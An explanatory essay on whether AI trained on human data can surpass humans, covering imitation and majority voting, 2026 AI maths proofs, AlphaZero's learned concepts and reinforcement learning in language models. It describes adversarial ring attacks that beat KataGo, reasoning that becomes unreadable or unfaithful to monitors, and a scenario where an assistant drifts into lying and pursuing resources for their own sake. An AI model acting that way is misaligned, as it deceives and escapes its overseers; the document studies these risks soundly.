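A model that only imitates experts can't outperform the best of them if every expert answers every question equally often. A perfectly trained model gives each answer the probability (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)/k, where k is the number of experts and fᵢ is the probability that expert i gives that answer. The model's accuracy is therefore the average of the experts' accuracies, which can't be higher than the highest of them. For example, if three advisers are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies them is right 60% of the time.

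The model can do better if it stops drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, an answer with a probability of 60% comes up 60% of the time. Lower temperatures favour likelier answers. If the only other answer has a probability of 40%, the usual formula makes the first come up 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is the one most of its sources would have given.

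Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if the advisers all make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many there are. And if each of three independent advisers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than any single adviser.

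Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They took games from the chess website Lichess and trained separate models on those between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. On such rating scales, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% of the points. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being shown a board or given the rules.

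At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they were rated no higher than the players they learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players usually play reasonable moves and occasionally make different blunders, because a low temperature then acts like a vote among them, removing the blunders and keeping the moves that most of them would find.

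The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who does. In positions that came up often, moves in the 1500 data were less varied than in the other two sets, which fits this explanation. Stronger players may fall short mostly because they all lack certain ideas, and a vote among them can't supply those. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert can't.

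### Choosing experts and combining what they know

Voting is only one of three routes that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

To test whether a model would remove experts' errors, they gave each expert a random 20% of the facts and had it write falsehoods about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Unlike the questions in the example of the advisers who were right 40% of the time, these had many possible wrong answers. The experts' errors were spread across them, so the right answer was often still the most common one.

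A model can also learn which expert to imitate on each question. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70%. If only lawyers write about law and only doctors write about medicine, a model that imitates the text scores 90%. This doesn't require a low temperature, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. In the experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. This is probably why one chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. It doesn't work for subjects where the least knowledgeable people write most of the text.

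The third route is to combine knowledge that no one person has. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born, a model that learns from both could say where the company's founder was born. This was much harder, and the models got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that didn't combine facts. Varied phrasing in the training text raised their score to 37%. When the models could write out the intermediate step, they got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into choosing the right expert for each step.

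All three routes take a model beyond any individual, but they start from things somebody already knew. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering new skills. None clearly takes a model beyond the "max human" level, since a large enough group of people could also vote, consult specialists and pool what they know.

If many unsolved problems need only a combination of ideas from fields whose experts rarely talk to each other, a model trained on text from all those fields could still solve them without inventing anything fundamentally new.

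### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model settled a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* quotes the company as saying that the ideas were well known to algebraic number theorists, but that their relevance to geometry was a great surprise.

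Mathematicians differed on how original this was. The Decoder reports that the number theorist Arul Shankar saw "original ingenious ideas" in the work, while Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, said it contained no fundamentally new geometric tools. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Daniel Litt guessed that the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had tried and missed something. He added that such problems might not be rare.

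In July, ChatGPT produced a proof about covering a network with loops so that every connection lies on exactly two of them. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, this proof also needed surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

Later results are harder to explain as lucky finds. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single model. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried the model on about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, and that each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average.

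Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. The Ukrainian report *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (РБК-Україна) notes that people had proved it only in two dimensions. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which people had proved in up to three dimensions.

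In the same announcement, OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says researchers had long assumed the hypothesis to be true. A vote among experts would have given the wrong answer, so removing their errors can't explain this result, although combining their knowledge might.

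In November OpenAI's models solved two open problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

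The other result is about geometry. The constraints in such a problem define a shape with flat sides, and a common way to find the best plan is to walk along the shape's edges from corner to corner. Warren Hirsch conjectured that the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, that limit is 6 − 3 = 3 edges, which is enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial, a formula that grows fairly slowly, would always give enough edges, and Huiberts writes that they disagreed. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

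Few people have been able to follow the autumn proofs, so it is hard to say whether they use familiar ideas. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The mathematician James Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Another mathematician, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that the paper was not written for humans. Mathematicians mostly write papers that other mathematicians can read, so this is weak evidence that the model was doing something other than predicting what mathematicians would write, though it may simply be bad at explaining its work.

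These results show that a model trained on human text can go beyond what the best people have done. They don't rule out the higher limit that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved, so a strong group of people might have solved it within a few years. More generally, if people can check a proof, it is hard to show that no conceivable group of people could have found it.

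### Why the proofs don't settle what imitation can do

The models behind these proofs learned through reinforcement learning as well as imitation. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two reasons why language models can outperform people. They learn from far more text than any person could read, and many also go through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can take a system past human ability without any human examples, as it did with the chess program AlphaZero. OpenAI's reasoning models have had a great deal of it, so when one of them proves a theorem, we can't tell how much imitation contributed.

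A model combined with a reliable checker can also do much better than the model's typical attempt. Suppose a model that has only learned to imitate has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a reliable program checks each one, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. OpenAI reports that it tested how often its models solved the Erdős problem with different amounts of computing, but the test doesn't separate the effect of extra computing from that of training.

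A cleaner test would be to take a base model trained only on text that people wrote before a certain date, with no reinforcement learning, and give it problems that people or AI solved later. By 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post was calling the question of what pure text prediction could achieve academic, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training. That is reasonable if the aim is only to know how capable AI will become, but using human behaviour to predict AI still requires knowing which abilities came from copying people.

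Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field for AI. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas a medical experiment is slow, costs money and often gives an ambiguous result. Models may therefore surpass people first in fields where they can easily check their own work. In those fields, the best human performance would be a poor guide to the models' limits.

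## What do systems that learn without human examples do differently?

The models behind the proofs of 2026 learned from human text as well as from results, so we can't tell from their success what each kind of learning contributed. Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train one program on records of human games and another on only the rules and who won. If human-like play comes only from copying people, the second program should show little of it.

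The best-known programs that learn without human examples come from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, plays Go. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. Its successor, AlphaZero, uses much the same method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. An earlier program, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from human games.

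### How self-play works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. It began as a neural network with random settings, so its first games were random. The programmers supplied the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

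Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates who is winning there. The simulations favour moves that have led to good positions so far, and they give a bonus to moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to P√N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number that tried the move. After 100 simulations, an untried move gets ten times the bonus it would get if nine of them had tried it. After all 1,600 simulations, the program plays a move that the search tried often.

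When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program trains the network on the positions from the game. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 70% of its simulations on it, training pushes the 10% towards 70%. If the network rated a position as even and the player to move went on to win, training raises the estimate. In symbols, training reduces (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. Here v is the predicted result, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and pₐ and πₐ are the probabilities that the network and the search give to move a.

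The improved network plays the next batch of games. Because its searches start from better guesses, they find better moves, and the network then learns from those moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

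### The same network, trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, mostly by amateurs, from an online Go server. In tests on professional games, this network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also seems to have been better at predicting who would win the professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's data, although a sentence in the text reverses this result.

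This supports the claim that systems that imitate people take on human limits, because a network that learns to predict people's moves has to learn the weak ones along with the strong ones. But those limits may not last if the system is then trained in another way. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then learned from self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human games may have left Master with some bad habits, but Master also used hand-designed features of the position, so the match doesn't isolate the cause. Today's language models, which learn from people first and from results later, are more like Master than AlphaGo Zero.

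A program that had never seen a human game still chose the same move as professionals about half the time. This could not have happened by chance, because there are often hundreds of legal moves in Go. Training on human games added only about five percentage points. A larger self-play network, which trained for 40 days and became much stronger, matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%. By this measure, becoming far better than humans did not make the program's moves less human. Much of the likeness must come from the task, since strong play leads people and programs to many of the same moves.

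AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later favoured previously unknown variations. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do. But it was slow to learn about ladders (chases that can run across the whole board), even though they are among the first things people learn.

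### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Two systems can choose the same moves by different procedures, as in Marr's example of adding machines. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore looked inside the network that AlphaZero uses for chess. They chose concepts that a program can calculate for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. For each concept, they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested whether it could predict the concept in new positions. If it succeeded where probes on the raw board or on an untrained network failed, self-play had made the concept easier to read from the network's activity.

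The probes could read many concepts from the network. In a longer preprint of the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. The probes could not read some concepts well, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Most of the failures involved pawns, possibly because there are many pawns and the probes could use only a small part of the network.

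The concepts appeared in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. Material, roughly the total value of a player's pieces, began to influence AlphaZero's judgement of positions by step 2,000 of a million training steps. King safety and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Standard openings emerged between steps 25,000 and 60,000, and by step 128,000 the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games from different stages before seeing these measurements, and also concluded that the program first learned what pieces were worth and then improved at judging attacks on the king.

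A successful probe shows that information is present, but doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues also could not explain most of the patterns they found in the network's later layers, the last stages of its calculation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found something similar in a different network, which plays chess without searching ahead. Probes recognised human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Guessing would give about 50%. They call the deeper layers alien, which may be too strong, since a network could use a concept early and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

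AlphaZero's chess openings became less varied as it trained, while human openings became more varied over the centuries. At first the network gave all 20 possible opening moves about the same probability. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, then fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the 20th century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four moves. Part of the contrast may arise because the human records mostly show fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

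Some differences from people are also due to chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Two settled on one reply with a probability of around 90%, and two settled on the other. A researcher who studied only one run might have mistaken its preference for a discovery about chess.

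### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

Probes can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They searched for a direction v in the network's activity such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ is the activity along a rejected one. Such a direction might represent something the chosen line achieves, like keeping the pieces active. When several directions fitted, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to involve few parts of the network.

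Many of these directions would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

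The second filter was for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could always reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of human ones, which removed a further 27.1%. This tests whether an idea shows up in human play, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom use could also pass. In one late layer, human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's games 8,269. This difference of about 5% gives no sign that human play is much narrower, though it doesn't measure how much the two sets overlap.

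Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

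In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players know every part of this plan, but one grandmaster described a plan from the same concept as "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely and gives less weight to material.

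The improvement is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Only four took part, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The solutions may also have just taught them to look for stranger moves. A second group that studied equally surprising positions with no concept in common would help separate these explanations.

### How superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

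Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses that people don't have. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of its games, although KataGo was searching enough to play well above the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour.

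The opponent was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The trick worked even when he gave KataGo nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

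KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the opponent won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A KataGo network from May 2024 had much more training on such positions and searched deeply, but still lost 56% of its games to a new version of the ring attack. A network from the end of 2023, using shallower but still superhuman searches, lost 91% of its games to an unrelated trick that led it to give away two stones.

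For the second defence, researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to attacks it had seen, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute beat it 81% of the time. The third defence replaced the network with one of a different design, and ring attacks beat that too. The defences did make some attacks need more computing, especially when the defender searched deeply.

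Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the network's design has been ruled out. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how a ring of stones affects its usual way of judging whether a group is safe. Confirming this would require attacking an equally strong program that had learned from human games. People may also have weaknesses that stay hidden because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster. But novices can learn from a simple explanation to defend against the ring attack and its variations, while the programs were trained on many examples and still failed when the shape changed slightly.

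### Why games may be a poor guide

Programs that never saw a human move learned much of what people know about Go and chess, so much of that knowledge must follow from the games themselves. In the chess study, AlphaZero mostly combined familiar ideas in new ways, which may be why grandmasters could learn some of these combinations from a few examples. It would be risky to expect the same mix of familiar and new ideas in other kinds of work.

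In a game, the program knows exactly what each move does and can easily try millions of them. Someone planning a hospital or a foreign policy can't replay the next ten years to see which plan works best. Games also have a clear winner, whereas people disagree about what makes a good essay or a good company. If people have to grade the work, their tastes and blind spots again influence what the system learns. Silver and Hassabis themselves suggested using similar methods on "structured problems", such as protein folding.

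A shared goal and fixed rules probably also lead people and programs towards the same ideas. Open-ended tasks often have many acceptable solutions, so systems that learn without human examples might differ from people, and from each other, far more than the two replies in the Ruy Lopez do. Skill can be narrow even within chess. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, but drops to nearly amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled positions.

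Failures are also easier to notice in games, because it is clear who lost. Even so, Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues found its weaknesses. A similar weakness in a system that gives business or medical advice could go unnoticed for longer, because it is often hard to tell whether a bad outcome came from bad advice or bad luck.

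## Does reinforcement learning make language models less human-like?

Reinforcement learning made AlphaGo Master far stronger than the human players it had first copied, but it may not do the same for language models. If it only makes a language model choose the best of what it could already write, the model should stay about as human-like as its training text. If it builds abilities that no writer of that text had, evidence about people may become a worse guide to how the model behaves.

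### How a model learns from its own attempts

Suppose a developer has a large set of maths problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. For coding tasks, the program runs the model's code and checks whether it passes tests.

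A common version of the method, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a weight of (r − m) / s, where r is its score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

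The model therefore has to produce a success by chance before training can strengthen it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training of this kind can't reach an output whose probability is exactly zero. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the rarity of the right solution matters.

Training can also gradually make a rare solution common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If practice on problems with only one or two steps raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time, even if nobody has written a ten-step solution for it to copy.

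### What a model can solve in many tries

Researchers often test whether reinforcement learning has added an ability by giving a model many tries at each problem before and after the training. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

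Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is about 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, which makes it much more useful, but its pass@100 has fallen to 50% because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, the larger of the base models led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of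 training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

A model can guess the right number after bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the attempts at problems that the models seldom got right. In one set, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems.

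Some later work supports this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents errors in arithmetic.

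This is good evidence that a fairly short period of reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

In a project called ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems its base model did not solve even with very many tries. The gains continued on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but levelled off on other tasks.

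Results like this are hard to interpret because nobody can check all of an ordinary model's training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by inventing a small language of letters and rewriting rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They pre-trained a small model on chains of single replacements, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to one target letter. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether each replacement was valid. The answers also had a maximum length, which was too short to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time.

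With 1,024 tries per problem, the pre-trained model solved 17.5% of the test problems but none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from those groups within 16 tries. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts overtook single replacements only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed much of the gain.

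The researchers also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation teaches the model that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the simplification of logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could again solve problems in 16 tries that the starting model rarely solved in 1,024. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which no training example had shown or required. "Xor" is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false and adds nothing. The model applied this rule correctly in seven of the nine test circuits where it used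 or could have used it.

These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure from parts that the model has only learned separately. But a new ability can still be human-like. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the shortcuts to chunking, in which people such as chess players learn to treat several familiar pieces or steps as one. The shortcuts also depended on what the model had imitated in pre-training. They didn't reliably appear when the pre-training data contained replacements that shortened the string but seldom showed several of them in a row.

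Evidence from AI agents that use tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 100 questions that take two searches, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent first has to find out who the director is. With 64 tries at each question, after reinforcement learning the agent could solve five questions that it couldn't before, and could no longer solve one that it could. On 100 maths problems, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three. Changes of a few problems can therefore happen by chance, and the search result may be partly due to chance too. Training on expert demonstrations of the same search tasks reduced the number of two-search questions the agent could solve from 77 to 73.

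Whether models learn to combine skills also seems to depend on the task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could then solve puzzles with more numbers and arrangements of operations they had not practised. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual maths skills, but no gain on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

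Marks and colleagues cite two further studies with contrasting results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn ciphers unlike those common in their pre-training text. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Fine-tuning can use demonstrations instead of rewards, so the chess result is better evidence about post-training in general than about reinforcement learning.

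*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could help separate the two effects for fine-tuning on examples. For each training answer, it takes the model's prediction error when it first sees that answer and subtracts the finished model's average error on new answers. It then adds up the differences. Suppose a model starts by guessing yes-or-no answers at random, an error of one bit per answer, and ends up always right. If it improves abruptly after ten examples, the total is about 10 bits, and it probably had the ability already. If it needs 10,000 examples to reach the same accuracy, the total could be about 10,000 bits, and training probably taught it something.

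### Why the studies disagree

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that the result depends on how familiar the task is. They pre-trained a small image-recognition network on data in which some classes were much more common than others. When they then used reinforcement learning on the rare classes, pass@k rose and then fell, because the network was forgetting the common classes. Networks that started from random settings didn't lose coverage in this way.

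If language models behave similarly, forgetting could hide real gains in mathematics, where the base model can already solve many problems. On an unfamiliar puzzle, the model has little to forget, so gains would be easier to see. That would explain why Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team reached different conclusions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning selected among strategies a small maths model already had, and could also improve those strategies when the training problems became harder.

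Nguyen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning changed the internal features of language models very little. They could often approximate the model after reinforcement learning by starting from the base model and assuming that each small adjustment had an effect proportional to its size. So these models, at least, kept most of what they had learned from human text.

The experiments mostly used small models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and much less training than leading developers use. They therefore don't settle what reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

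### Reasoning that people find hard to read

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less like a person's even when its answers still look normal. If the score depends only on the answer, the model isn't rewarded for reasoning in clear English. Training will strengthen useful abbreviations and may also strengthen pointless habits that happened to occur in successful attempts.

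In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model often mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek later developed DeepSeek-R1 and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Bilingual people mix languages too, so this is only a small step away from human reasoning. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported stranger examples. In its reasoning, OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "vantage" where they made little sense in ordinary English. The words may have been a private shorthand or just a habit.

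A model can also reason without words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model called Coconut to take its own internal state as its next input, instead of a token it had written. The state can represent several possible next steps at once, which a single written word can't do. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic puzzles that needed planning, but worse on school maths. Its training didn't use reinforcement learning, so its wordless reasoning came from the way the model worked. If developers adopt such methods widely, people will be able to read much less of models' reasoning.

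Readable reasoning can also be inaccurate. Google reported in October 2026 that a model's written reasoning can stop reflecting the shortcuts the model takes.

Some people conclude that reinforcement learning must do more than select personas, because a model that only chose among human characters would keep reasoning in a broadly human way. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts that the reasoning will stay readable. It should if the model treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts. But if the reasoning is only a computation that helps the model write the Assistant's reply, it could become unreadable while the Assistant still behaves like a person.

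### Are stronger assistants less like characters?

Commenters on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether more capable assistants are already less persona-like. One sceptic said they clearly are, because good answers used to require carefully worded prompts and the exact wording now matters much less, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had moved models away from predicting text. The sceptic also doubted that personas would have much influence on a model capable of taking over the world.

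A defender of the persona theory replied that a model can behave less like a base model and still be playing a character. For example, it could simulate a person who knows something no human knows. Another commenter thought the change in prompting showed models becoming more human-like, since a person also understands a request however it is phrased. On this view, most of a model's ability to pursue goals comes from having learned to predict people, and reinforcement learning builds on that ability.

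The declining effect of wording doesn't settle the argument, because the persona selection model predicts much the same change as the sceptic's account. If post-training has already established that a helpful expert will answer, a clumsy question should matter less. The defender's example doesn't settle it either, because if a persona can know and do anything, calling the system a persona no longer helps us much to predict how it will act.

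Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, expects training to distort the persona instead of replacing it. In that scenario, developers first give a model a stable identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. They then train it heavily to complete long tasks, which begins to change that identity. The model stops counting a convenient phrase as a lie, or comes to treat helpfulness as a reason to lie. It may at first gather information and resources to help people, but eventually pursue them for their own sake, because working out the original reason each time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way.

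Kokotajlo agreed that the final system would have developed from the Assistant, as a bat's wing did from an ancestral forelimb, but would not resemble any character in the pre-training text. This is a scenario rather than a finding, but if it happened, evidence about humans would stop applying gradually. Predictions about honesty might fail while predictions about conversational style still worked.

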